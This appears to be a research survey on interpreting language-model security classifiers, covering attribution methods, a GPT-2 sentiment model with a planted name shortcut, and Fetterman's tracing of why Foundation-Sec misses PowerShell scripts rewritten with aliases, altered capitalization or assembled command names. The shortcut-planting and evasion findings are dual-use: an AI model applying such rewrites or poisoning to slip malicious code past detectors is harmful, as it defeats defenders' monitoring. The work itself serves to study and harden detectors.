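Because BERT and many other encoders normalise the stream itself after every addition, each later normalisation rescales everything already in it. Let $o_\lambda$ be the output of the $\lambda$-th attention part or MLP layer, counting both kinds together. The stream then becomes

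$$x_\lambda = g_\lambda \odot \frac{x_{\lambda-1} + o_\lambda - \mu_\lambda}{s_\lambda} + b_\lambda,$$

where $\mu_\lambda$ is the average entry of $x_{\lambda-1}+o_\lambda$, $s_\lambda$ is the standard deviation of its entries, $g_\lambda$ and $b_\lambda$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed that the final vector is still an exact sum of four terms:

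$$e = i + h + f + c.$$

Here $i$ comes from the input embedding, $h$ from the attention heads and $f$ from the MLP layers. The term $c$ collects the learned constants and the averages that the normalisations subtract. If $\Lambda$ is the number of attention parts and MLP layers, the output $o_\lambda$, without its constants, appears in the sum as

$$\frac{g_\lambda \odot g_{\lambda+1} \odot \cdots \odot g_\Lambda}{s_\lambda\, s_{\lambda+1} \cdots s_\Lambda} \odot o_\lambda.$$

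In a 12-layer encoder, the first attention part's output passes through 24 normalisations and the last MLP layer's output through one. If every divisor were 1.25 and every $g$ were 1, an output of size 1 would directly contribute 0.8 from the last MLP layer, but less than 0.005 from the first attention part. The early output could still have a large effect through the later components that read it.

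Mickus and colleagues measured how far each term points in the final vector's direction. By this measure, the embedding made up about 4.5% of the final vector in the ordinary BERT base model, and $c$ made up to 23%. Both shares were much lower in two versions fine-tuned for other tasks.

Direct logit attribution fails if a researcher applies the readout to a component's raw output and ignores the later normalisations. Their learned gains scale some entries more than others, so even the sign of the credit can be wrong. Correcting for only some of the normalisations can be worse than ignoring them all. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) scored the importance of input tokens in a BERT sentiment classifier and compared the scores with a gradient-based measure. The rank correlation was 0.73 when they ignored both normalisations in each layer, −0.21 when they included only the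 first, and 0.77 when they included both. The gradient-based measure is not ground truth, but the drop to −0.21 is hard to dismiss.

Even with the full formula, the divisors depend on the components, which can flip a verdict in BERT but not in Llama. Suppose early components in BERT have added 2.0 towards malicious, and another early head has written a long vector unrelated to either class. The next divisor is 2, which reduces the 2.0 to 1.0. A later component then subtracts 1.5, and the verdict is benign at −0.5. Without the unrelated vector, the divisor would be 1, the total would be 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the verdict would be malicious. Removing that head therefore flips the verdict, even though its direct attribution is zero.

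The exact method is to remove one output, hold all the others at their saved values, and recompute every later normalisation and the classification layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses a similar idea to adapt the logit lens to a chess network that normalises after each addition. The adapted lens sets the outputs of all later components to zero but keeps the later normalisations. The moves read out this way generally got stronger with depth, which suggests the adapted lens gives meaningful readings.

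### Finding a benign counterpart

In the name task, a researcher can replace "Mary" with "Alice" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A malicious script has no obvious benign counterpart. An intruder's download script and an administrator's might differ only in the address, or only in who ran them, which isn't in the text. Researchers have three main substitutes for a benign counterpart.

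| Comparison | Example | Advantage | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | Change only the download address | Token positions can line up | Malice with the edited feature |
| Matched pair | A real benign script with the same command | Both texts are natural | Malice with topic, coding style and anything else left unmatched |
| Class average | Internal values averaged over benign scripts | Needs no pairing | Malice with every average difference between the classes |

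A minimal edit tests only what the researcher thought to change. If the edit is a new address, patching finds the components that process addresses. The edited script may also not be benign, and an edit that deletes a line shifts every later token. Sandmann and colleagues describe a method, introduced in earlier work on the same chess network, that selects small changes to the board that strongly affect the network's output but barely affect a weaker network's. A security team could look for edits that change its detector's verdict but not that of a simple keyword filter. Patching would then be more likely to find components that do more than spot keywords.

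Matched pairs avoid artificial text, but the two scripts rarely line up token by token. Patching position 40 might replace part of an address with part of a comment, so results are much easier to interpret at the final position than at earlier ones. Fetterman controlled for script length as well as the shared command, but benign scripts might still contain more comments or tidier variable names. Researchers can check for this by patching between two malicious scripts matched in the same way. If this moves the margin, in either direction, about as much as patching between a malicious and a benign script does, the component probably responds to ordinary differences between scripts.

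In *Dissecting the Black Box*, a study of vulnerable code, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) took a class average over safe functions and inserted it into runs on vulnerable ones. Like mean ablation, this can insert a vector that no real input produces. In some tests they also multiplied the average by up to 8, which makes the result even less informative about the model's normal computation.

### A text classifier with a planted shortcut

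Researchers can avoid the counterfactual problem by planting the feature themselves. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with film reviews in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2 to label two-sentence extracts as negative (A) or positive (B), and compared only the logits of those two letters. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Each name was in roughly 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3%).

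The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions: with its original name, with the positive-linked name and with the negative-linked name. The table gives the average accuracy of four trained models.

| Test reviews | Positive-linked name | Original name | Negative-linked name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name cut accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the drop was 72 points and the model got almost every misleading case wrong. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because such names are rare in it and point to the right answer. A malware detector could learn a similar shortcut from a file name or an author's signature that recurs in its training data.

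To find the mechanism, Eshuijs and colleagues applied path patching to 200 positive reviews containing the negative-linked name, using a random name of the same gender and token length as the counterfactual. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect on the label, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. No MLP layer had a significant direct effect, but several, especially the first, affected the label through what those heads copied. Probably, the MLP layers add information at the name's position and the heads turn it into a push towards one label. In a decoder, the name's position can't contain information from later in the review, so this push doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes after the name.

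They then inserted this circuit's values from the run with the negative-linked name into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a substantial part of the effect lies outside the circuit.

In one model, ablating the heads that wrote most strongly towards a label reduced the average accuracy drop from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy recovered almost completely on positive reviews with the misleading name, but on negative ones it reached only 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the original names.

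This is good evidence that component-level analysis can locate and weaken a shortcut in a classifier. But the shortcut was strong, which made it easier to find. When the names were rarer in training, the effect spread over more components, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished the planted name from a random one. Real shortcuts in security data may be weak and numerous, and nobody knows in advance which words to swap.

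### When "benign" is the default answer

A model needs evidence to choose either "Mary" or "John", but a security classifier may output "benign" only because it detected nothing suspicious. In that case, removing almost any important component could turn a malicious verdict into a benign one, whether or not that component detects malware.

Suppose a detector starts from a margin of −1. Evidence of malice adds 5, and evidence of routine administration subtracts 2.

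| What the ablation removes | Margin, malicious script | Margin, benign script |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −3 |
| Evidence of malice | −1 | −3 |
| A component that all the evidence depends on | −1 | −1 |
| Evidence of routine administration | 4 | −1 |

In both the second and third rows, the detector judges every script benign. Only the benign script's margin shows that one ablation removed a specific signal while the other broke the detector. The last ablation removes real evidence without changing any verdict.

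When Al Atiiq and colleagues replaced layer 10's values with averages, their model still recognised 96.9% of safe functions but only 19.3% of vulnerable ones. A model that always answered "safe" would recognise 100% of safe functions and no vulnerable ones. The pattern, which they call a "Safety Default", is therefore weak evidence that layer 10 itself detects vulnerabilities.

Removing parts of the input, rather than components, can cause a related problem called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an image classifier giving the wrong class whichever small region is masked, apparently because it responds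 to the mask. Both cases suggest that an answer can change because of the removal itself.

A team can check for this by ablating randomly chosen components with outputs of similar size. If that also pushes malicious scripts towards benign, the original result is not specific to the component that was ablated. Denoising provides stronger evidence. If inserting a head's value from a malicious script into a benign run raises the margin well above the default, a fallback to "benign" can't explain the result. If the margin doesn't rise, the test is less informative, because denoising misses components in AND cases.

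### Balanced test sets and rare attacks

Interpretability studies usually use equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs and keep only those the model classifies correctly. Fetterman started with 380 pairs and dropped the 87 in which the model misclassified at least one script. Al Atiiq and colleagues used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions, and ran their ablations only on those the model classified correctly. Outside security, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) also defines a circuit for an image class using only correctly classified images.

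Filtering out the examples a model gets wrong makes sense when the aim is to explain how it gets the right answer, since patching needs two runs with clearly different margins. But this excludes the missed malware and false alarms that a security team most needs to understand. It also sets the starting accuracy at 100%, so no disturbance can raise it. On unfiltered data, an ablation would correct some errors by chance.

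Class balance also affects how important a head looks under mean ablation. Suppose a head adds 5 to the margin for malicious scripts and nothing for benign ones. Its average is 2.5 over a balanced set, so mean ablation lowers a malicious script's margin from 4 to 1.5 and the verdict stays the same. If 1 script in 1,000 is malicious, the average is 0.005, so the margin falls to about −1 and the verdict flips to benign.

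The rarity of attacks also changes what an alert means. If a proportion $\pi$ of scripts is malicious, and the detector catches a proportion $r$ of those and wrongly flags a proportion $f$ of the benign ones, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 100 of 100,000 scripts are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of malicious scripts and flags 1% of benign ones raises 99 real alerts and 999 false ones.

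| Share of inputs that are malicious | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 99% |
| 5.4% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The middle row uses the proportion of vulnerable functions in DiverseVul, a large collection of C and C++ code that Al Atiiq and colleagues cite. So even an unbalanced research dataset can make a detector look far more useful than it would be where attacks are rare.

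A team might respond by raising the alert threshold, which changes which components matter for verdicts. Suppose the margin $m$ gives accurate log odds on balanced data. If 1 in 1,000 scripts is malicious, the odds that a given script is malicious are $e^m/999$, so an alert is more likely to be real than false only if the margin exceeds $\ln 999$, or about 6.9. An ablation that lowers a margin from 8 to 5 doesn't change the verdict at a threshold of zero, but it would suppress the alert at a threshold of 6.9.

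With a 1% false-alarm rate, a random sample of 300 benign scripts would contain only about three false alarms, and keeping only correctly classified scripts would remove those too. Yet in deployment, false alarms would make up 91% of the alerts analysts review. A team should therefore collect false alarms and missed attacks separately, and test whether a circuit found on correct cases also reproduces those mistakes.

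## A traced classifier of malicious PowerShell scripts

Fetterman's June 2026 study applies many of these methods to Foundation-Sec, a security model that anyone can download. Fetterman traced the model's "malicious" verdict to a handful of attention heads, looked for the same heads in Llama, and tried to explain why Foundation-Sec misses some rewritten scripts that Llama catches.

### A route from layer 0 to layer 12

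The scripts came from a labelled collection of 2,556, about half of them malicious. Fetterman grouped them into seven families by the suspicious command or option they contain, such as `DownloadFile` or `Invoke-WebRequest`, and formed the matched pairs within each family. Filtering reduced the original 380 pairs to 293, which contain only 456 different scripts. Many scripts appear more than once, so the 293 results are not fully independent.

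In Foundation-Sec, the interventions suggested a route that starts at head 0.11 (head 11 in layer 0) and continues through heads 12.15, 12.5 and 12.4. Fetterman calls head 0.11 an early detector, but because it is in layer 0, it reads only token embeddings. It can respond to which tokens occur and where, but not to what they do together, so any judgement about context has to come from later components.

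Patching this route lowered the average margin by 77%, from 4.71 to 1.10, but flipped only 87 of the 293 malicious verdicts to benign. The results by family help explain why most verdicts didn't change despite the large drop in margin.

| Family | Pairs | Average fall in margin | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DownloadFile` | 146 | 4.84 | 29 (20%) |
| `DownloadString` | 43 | 3.77 | 19 (44%) |
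| `FromBase64String` | 35 | 1.19 | 13 (37%) |
| `IEX` | 25 | 3.03 | 8 (32%) |
| `Invoke-WebRequest` | 19 | 1.92 | 9 (47%) |
| `Invoke-Expression` | 18 | 1.46 | 9 (50%) |
| `-EncodedCommand` | 7 | 1.41 | 0 |
| All | 293 | 3.61 | 87 (30%) |

A verdict flips only if the patch removes more than that script's margin. `DownloadFile` accounts for half of the pairs and two thirds of the total fall in margin, but only a third of the flips. Four in five of its scripts were still classified as malicious after an average loss of 4.84, so they probably started with margins well above 4.71. The `FromBase64String` scripts lost only 1.19 on average, yet 37% of their verdicts flipped, so many must already have been close to the threshold.

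The 77% figure therefore mostly reflects `DownloadFile`. If every family counted equally, the average fall would be about 2.5 instead of 3.6. In 70% of the pairs, the rest of the model still produced a malicious verdict after the patch, so this route is important but isn't the whole mechanism.

The direction of the patching is unclear. Fetterman presents the results as evidence that the route is sufficient for the verdict. Showing sufficiency normally requires denoising, which should raise the margin, but all the reported effects are decreases, as noising would produce. If the experiment used noising, it shows that the margin depends on this route, but not that the route could turn a benign verdict into a malicious one.

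Fetterman also patched several groups of layer-12 heads. The paper lists the same four heads (12.15, 12.5, 12.4 and 12.28) for two of these groups, yet patching one flipped about 78 verdicts and patching the other flipped about 86. One group is labelled "Top-5", so its list probably omits a fifth head. The missing head is most likely 12.2, which Fetterman elsewhere reports as weakening the patching results.

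### Did both models inherit the route?

Both models derive from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta base model not trained to follow instructions. Researchers at Cisco trained this base further on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text to make Foundation-Sec-8B (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*). They then turned it into a chat model by training it on example answers and human preferences (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). Meta separately made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same base, so neither model comes from the other, although Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Foundation-Sec's base model.

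Head 0.11 and layer 12 stood out in both models. In Llama, head 0.11 appeared in 14 of the 18 pairs in Fetterman's initial search, more often than any other early head. The most important heads in layer 12 only partly overlap between the two models. Fetterman also patched progressively larger sets of components on 74 pairs.

| | Foundation-Sec | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Main heads in layer 12 | 12.15, 12.5, 12.4, 12.28 | 12.28, 12.4, 12.3 |
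| Flips from the narrowest route | 24 | 11 |
| Flips from a stronger route | about 25 | 18 |
| Flips from a broad group of heads | about 25 | 36 |

Adding heads made almost no difference in Foundation-Sec but more than tripled the flips in Llama. This supports Fetterman's conclusion that further training concentrated an existing route into fewer heads rather than building a new detector. The simplest explanation is that both models inherited what they share from the Llama base. Fetterman didn't test the base itself, which would have been the most direct check.

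The study also compares the size of the patching effect in the two models, reporting −5.45 for Llama and −3.82 for Foundation-Sec. The Llama figure comes from the 74 pairs, but −3.82 matches Foundation-Sec's average over all 293, so the two figures probably come from different sets of scripts.

Research on other tasks makes inheritance plausible, especially for heads. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematical problems and used EAP-IG to find circuits at successive stages of training. The proportion of edges that changed was two to three times the proportion of nodes that did. Some of the edge changes may be noise from the circuit search, which caused most of the variation between circuits in Makou and colleagues' copying experiments.

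They deliberately chose problems that the original models solved poorly. On one addition and subtraction task, for example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79%. Earlier studies used tasks that the models could already do, and found that fine-tuning mainly added to the existing circuit. PowerShell classification resembles those earlier tasks, because Llama already classifies 95% of the scripts in the 74 pairs correctly. The route's survival is therefore not very surprising.

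Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions support the same conclusion. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters prompts that contradict a known fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared the heads that determine whether each model follows the prompt or its own knowledge. The overlap between the base and tuned versions was 0.60 to 0.82 for heads and 0.39 to 0.61 for edges, where 1 means identical lists. Suppressing the top five heads that favour the prompt made the base models follow false claims 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while ablating random late heads had almost no effect.

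Some evidence also comes from the Llama models closest to Fetterman's. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that the base and tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen share roughly 65% of their top-ranked edges. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that largely the same heads represent which task to do in Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version.

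Some kinds of training change circuits much more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on science questions kept only 52% to 59% of the heads in a Qwen model's original circuit. But the circuit found after fine-tuning contained 46% of all the model's heads, so a random selection of that size would have kept about 46% of the original circuit. An overlap of 52% is barely better than chance, which could mean that training reorganised the circuit or that the search for circuits was unreliable.

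*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) is more directly relevant because it studied continued pretraining, which gave Foundation-Sec most of its security knowledge. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this training replaced many edges in the circuits for factual recall during the first pass through the data. Foundation-Sec's heads could therefore have kept their positions while their connections changed considerably.

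Two heads in the same position may not do the same job, so moving parts from one model to another is a stronger test of inheritance. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested the heads that make models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into instruction-tuned models, which still switched answers about as often as before. Those weights therefore did not account for the difference between base and tuned behaviour.

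They also swapped attention patterns between two successive training stages in both OLMo-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B, another descendant of the Llama-3.1-8B base. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers closed 61% to 73% of the gap between the stages in how strongly a suggested answer affected the model.

The same approach would suit Fetterman's models, because their weight matrices have the same shapes. An engineer could copy Llama's layer-12 heads into Foundation-Sec, copy Llama's early MLP layers in a separate test, and see whether either change makes Foundation-Sec catch the rewritten scripts it now misses.

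### Misses on rewritten scripts

Fetterman next rewrote correctly classified malicious scripts without changing what they do. Each rewrite had to keep the script's addresses, command targets and arguments. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewrites, and Llama missed none.

| Kind of rewrite | Command affected | Missed by Foundation-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in alias instead of the full name | `Invoke-WebRequest` | 4 of 4 |
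| Indirect call | `DownloadString` | 2 of 6 |
| Name assembled while the script runs | `Invoke-Expression` | 4 of 4 |
| Changed capitalization | `Invoke-Expression` | 5 of 8 |
| Changed capitalization | `IEX`, the alias of `Invoke-Expression` | 4 of 4 |
| All others | Various | 0 of 127 |

The weakness is narrow, since Foundation-Sec still caught most kinds of disguised command, including several that hide the command's name more thoroughly than changing its capitalization does. The groups of rewrites are also very small. If Foundation-Sec misses 4 of 4, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 40% to 100%. Llama's 0 of 4 on the same rewrites is compatible with a miss rate of up to 60%. The overall contrast of 19 to 0 is hard to explain by chance, even though rewrites of the same original script aren't independent. But these results can't be used to estimate how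 often either model would miss such scripts in practice.

Llama's robustness may partly come from a greater tendency to classify any script as malicious. On the 74 pairs, its average margin for malicious scripts was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. If a rewrite affected both models equally, lowering the margin by 5, a script with Foundation-Sec's average margin would drop to −1.25 and be classified as benign, while one with Llama's average margin would drop to 3.15 and still be classified as malicious.

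But Llama raises more false alarms. It classified 141 of the 148 scripts in these pairs correctly, or 95.3%, compared with 100% for Foundation-Sec, and Fetterman attributes the difference to benign scripts. If all seven errors were false alarms, Llama wrongly flagged about 9% of the benign scripts. A fairer comparison would raise Llama's threshold until both models flag the same share of benign scripts, and then count the rewrites each model misses.

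Foundation-Sec's perfect score may itself be a product of the filtering, if the 74 pairs came from the filtered set.

It is also unclear which part of the training made Foundation-Sec brittle. In a post for Cisco, Fetterman explains that the model was trained on cybersecurity in general, not specifically to classify PowerShell. Results from these two models are therefore not enough to support the study's warning about models fine-tuned for a narrow classification task. The cause could be the security text or a difference between Cisco's and Meta's instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues found that such differences can matter. Suggested answers and similar cues swayed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less than they swayed the final version of Tulu-3-8B, which has the same base model.

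Testing the Llama base, Foundation-Sec-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each would help to separate these causes. The prompt format would need care, because Gupta and colleagues found that most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, which makes them hard to compare with tuned models.

When Fetterman changed the prompt to tell Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose and not its individual constructs, the model caught all four alias rewrites but began to miss other disguised uses of `Invoke-Expression`. It missed 12 of 43 rewrites with changed capitalization, up from 5, including some `DownloadString` scripts that it had caught before. A team that changes its prompt after one successful evasion should therefore retest every kind of rewrite, including those the model used to catch.

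### Reversed or outweighed?

Fetterman then examined Foundation-Sec's internal computation on the scripts it missed. With the alias rewrites, the layer-12 heads still wrote evidence of malice into the residual stream, but MLP computation turned the overall signal from malicious to benign before layer 13. With the assembled names, patching the attention components flipped all four verdicts, so these components could still affect the outcome. Fetterman's interpretation is that the signal survived in both cases but was reversed.

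Suppose we split the residual stream before layer 13 into what the heads and the MLP layers have added in the direction that separates malicious from benign scripts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Heads | MLP layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Rewritten script | +3 | −5 | −2 |

The heads contribute the same amount both times, but the total changes sign. A monitor that measured only the heads' contribution would still raise an alarm.

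MLP layers 0 to 12 probably respond to the rewritten text by adding evidence for benign that outweighs the signal from the layer-12 heads. Most of them can't be reading that signal and writing its opposite, as "reversal" suggests, because MLP layers 0 to 11 run before those heads. Only layer 12's own MLP layer can respond to the signal before layer 13. Fetterman attributes the effect to MLP layers 0 to 12 together and found no single layer that explains it.

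If one MLP layer were inverting the heads' output, an engineer might be able to repair the classifier by correcting that layer. But there is no obvious place to intervene if a dozen layers each push the result partway towards benign, and retraining on rewritten scripts may be more practical.

The internal measurements suggest that Llama's larger margins are not the whole explanation. Llama's signal before layer 13 stayed positive on the same rewritten scripts. Both models also use the same tokenizer, so they receive the same tokens as each other when a script's capitalization changes. Fetterman concludes that the difference must come from how training changed the MLP layers, but this doesn't follow from the shared tokenizer alone, because further training can also change the embeddings and the attention weights. Copying Llama's MLP layers into Foundation-Sec would test that conclusion directly.

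*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes two MLP neurons that clearly oppose the verdict in an instruction-tuned model but lean only weakly to one side in its base model. Tuning apparently strengthened their opposition. It could have had a similar effect in Foundation-Sec, but Fetterman didn't test individual neurons.

### The indicator sign test

Fetterman also proposes a test that looks for vulnerable command families before anyone writes a rewrite. For each malicious script, an engineer replaces the embeddings of the suspicious command's tokens with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary and records the change in the margin:

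$$\Delta = m_{\text{neutral}} - m_{\text{original}}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the command supported the malicious verdict, and a positive $\Delta$ means it counted against that verdict. The test flags a family when its average $\Delta$ is negative in the comparison model, here Llama, but positive in the security model.

It flagged only `Invoke-WebRequest`, for which the average was −1.60 in Llama and +1.13 in Foundation-Sec. In Foundation-Sec, $\Delta$ was positive for 14 of the 19 scripts. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 49% to 91%, so the command's role may be less consistent than one would expect from the average.

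Foundation-Sec missed all four alias rewrites in this family, but the sign of $\Delta$ predicts that they should be easier to catch. If the full command name counts against a malicious verdict, replacing it should raise the margin. Fetterman's explanation is that the alias also disrupts the stronger evidence from the rest of the script, such as the address and the arguments. The sign test doesn't measure this disruption. An alias is also a real word with its own learned associations, whereas the average embedding is a vector the model never receives in normal use.

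The test did not predict the other 15 misses. Thirteen involved `Invoke-Expression` or `IEX`, and two involved indirect use of `DownloadString`. Four of the seven families had at least one miss, so a family picked at random would have been vulnerable more often than not. A single correct flag is therefore weak evidence that the test works.

Fetterman suggests combining the test with a linear probe on the residual stream just before layer 13. The probe predicts how much each of four layer-12 heads contributes to the verdict, and a team would compare its average predictions for each family between the two models. Within Llama, the predictions correlated with the true contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. High correlations are less surprising here because the residual stream at that point is a sum that already includes the heads' outputs.

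It was harder to predict from Llama's internal values how much Foundation-Sec's layer-12 heads affect its verdict on each script. The correlation was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation between scripts, so Fetterman recommends using the probe to rank command families rather than to judge individual scripts.

Both checks take little compute, but so does testing the rewrites directly, which takes one run of the model per rewritten script. A team that already has a list of common rewrites should try them on every command family and use the probe and the sign test to decide where to look for new ones.

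## Detectors of vulnerable code, prompt injection and phishing

Fetterman patched individual components of the PowerShell classifiers and measured the effect on the margin. Three other studies from 2026 make claims about how security detectors work but support them with weaker tests. The study of vulnerable code reports an ablation for only one of the five attention heads it highlights. The study of prompt injection ablates groups of heads without comparing them with random heads. The study of phishing bases its claims about heads on attention patterns alone.

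### Does the model look for signs of safe code?

Al Atiiq and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2b, a pretrained Google model with 26 layers of eight attention heads each. They used 472 functions from PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ code that includes functions from before and after security fixes. They conclude that the model relies mainly on "safety detectors", which are heads that detect signs of safe code. One such sign is a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing past the end of an array. In their account, the model classifies a function as vulnerable when these heads find no such signs.

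To rank the heads, they compared vulnerable functions that the model had flagged (true positives, TP) with safe functions that it had cleared (true negatives, TN):

$$I_h = (\bar m_{TP} - \bar m_{TN}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{TN} - \bar H_{TP}).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight. $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The top five heads all had negative scores, from −0.49 for head 5.2 (head 2 in layer 5) to −0.41 for head 0.2.

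Vulnerable functions could produce such scores just by being longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has a largest weight of $1/n$ and an entropy of $\ln n$. If the vulnerable functions had 500 tokens and the safe ones 200, this head would score

$$(0.002 - 0.005) + 0.5\,(\ln 200 - \ln 500) \approx -0.46,$$

although it detects nothing. Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report the lengths, but their activation counts suggest a large difference. They found roughly 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. The residual stream has only 2,304 entries per token, so these counts probably add up over all the tokens in a function and grow with its length.

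A classifier can score well on vulnerability datasets using such superficial differences alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier given only word counts reached an F1 score of 86% on the older BigVul dataset. Attention is also a poor guide to where the flaw is. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) found little agreement between detectors' attention and the vulnerable lines, and almost none for the encoder CodeBERT on PrimeVul.

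### What the ablations show

When Al Atiiq and colleagues set the output of head 0.2 to zero, the model called fewer functions vulnerable, whereas removing a safety detector should make it call more. The model still recognised 95.1% of the safe functions, but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. The researchers report no ablation for the other four heads, including head 5.2, which they describe as the most important.

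The result for head 0.2 doesn't show that it detects vulnerabilities either, because removing a head in layer 0 can disturb almost everything that follows. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 Small. Of the five heads whose removal most reduced performance on a word-copying task, four were in the first two layers. On new examples, removing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But it also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to unrelated arithmetic questions by about 0.27.

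Al Atiiq and colleagues report percentages without counts for these ablations on correctly classified functions. The only counts that fit all the percentages to within rounding are 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. For example, the 6.02% that remained after one ablation is 5 of 83. If the model classified no other functions correctly before ablation, its accuracy was only 35% on the 236 vulnerable functions and 94% on the 236 safe ones. The table uses these reconstructed counts and assumes that every wrong answer was the other label.

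| Ablated component | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 83 | Safe functions flagged, of 222 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 (100%) | 0 |
| Layer 6 | 23 (28%) | 12 (5%) |
| Layer 7 | 16 (19%) | 82 (37%) |
| Layer 10 | 16 (19%) | 7 (3%) |
| Layer 11 | 5 (6%) | 78 (35%) |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 42 (51%) | 13 (6%) |
| Head 0.2 | 51 (61%) | 11 (5%) |

A model that detects vulnerabilities by the absence of safety signals should answer "vulnerable" by default, but most of these ablations moved the tested model towards "safe". Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the default as "vulnerable" in some parts of the paper and "safe" in others. They also suggest that layer 11 actively signals that a flaw is present, which is close to the direct detection they argue against elsewhere.

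Without layer 11, the model flagged 6% of vulnerable functions and 35% of safe ones, so it could still distinguish the classes to some extent, but in the wrong direction. The paper describes this model as effectively blind to vulnerabilities, but a blind model would flag both classes at about the same rate. The reversal may occur because some other difference between the classes, such as length, affects the verdict once layer 11's usual contribution is gone.

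The 20 neurons were the ones in layer 7 most active on vulnerable functions relative to safe ones, and they make up less than 0.2% of the layer. Removing them eliminated almost half of the model's correct detections and caused few false alarms on safe functions. This would make sense if the neurons carried direct evidence of vulnerability. However, the paper doesn't report the effect of removing 20 random or equally active neurons, and these neurons may also respond to function length.

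Inserting the average activation from safe functions into runs on vulnerable ones changed more than 45% of the verdicts at layer 14, but fewer than 20% at layers 0 to 9. Any large change to the activations might have a similar effect. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) used the same kind of replacement on models that were following injected instructions, and included controls for this possibility. The vulnerability study needs similar controls, such as inserting the average activation from other vulnerable functions.

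The claim that detection uses only "16% of model capacity" comes from the graph for a single function with a buffer overflow, in which 1,597 of the 9,944 nodes examined were active. These nodes are transcoder features, most of which are inactive by design, so the percentage reflects the design of the transcoders more than how much of Gemma is needed to detect vulnerabilities.

### Testing the detector on fixed code

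A better test of whether a model recognises safe code is to show it the same function before and after a security fix. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports this test on 68 models. A model that flags a proportion $p$ of functions at random gets $p(1-p)$ of the pairs right, flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the fixed one, and gets the same proportion backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones.

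For 37 of the 68 models, this net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma-2-9b-it, a larger relative of Al Atiiq's model, flagged both versions in 62% of pairs and cleared both in 25%. It labelled both versions correctly in 5.9% of pairs and reversed the labels in 6.5%. The two models from Fetterman's PowerShell study also did badly, with net scores of 0.3% for Llama and −1.9% for Foundation-Sec.

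The models' internal values contained more information than their verdicts. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9b-it ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 81% of pairs. Length explains some of this, because the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. But across 67 models, the median probe was still right for 78% of pairs whose two versions were nearly the same length. It did little better than chance when the fix removed code, so it had probably learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

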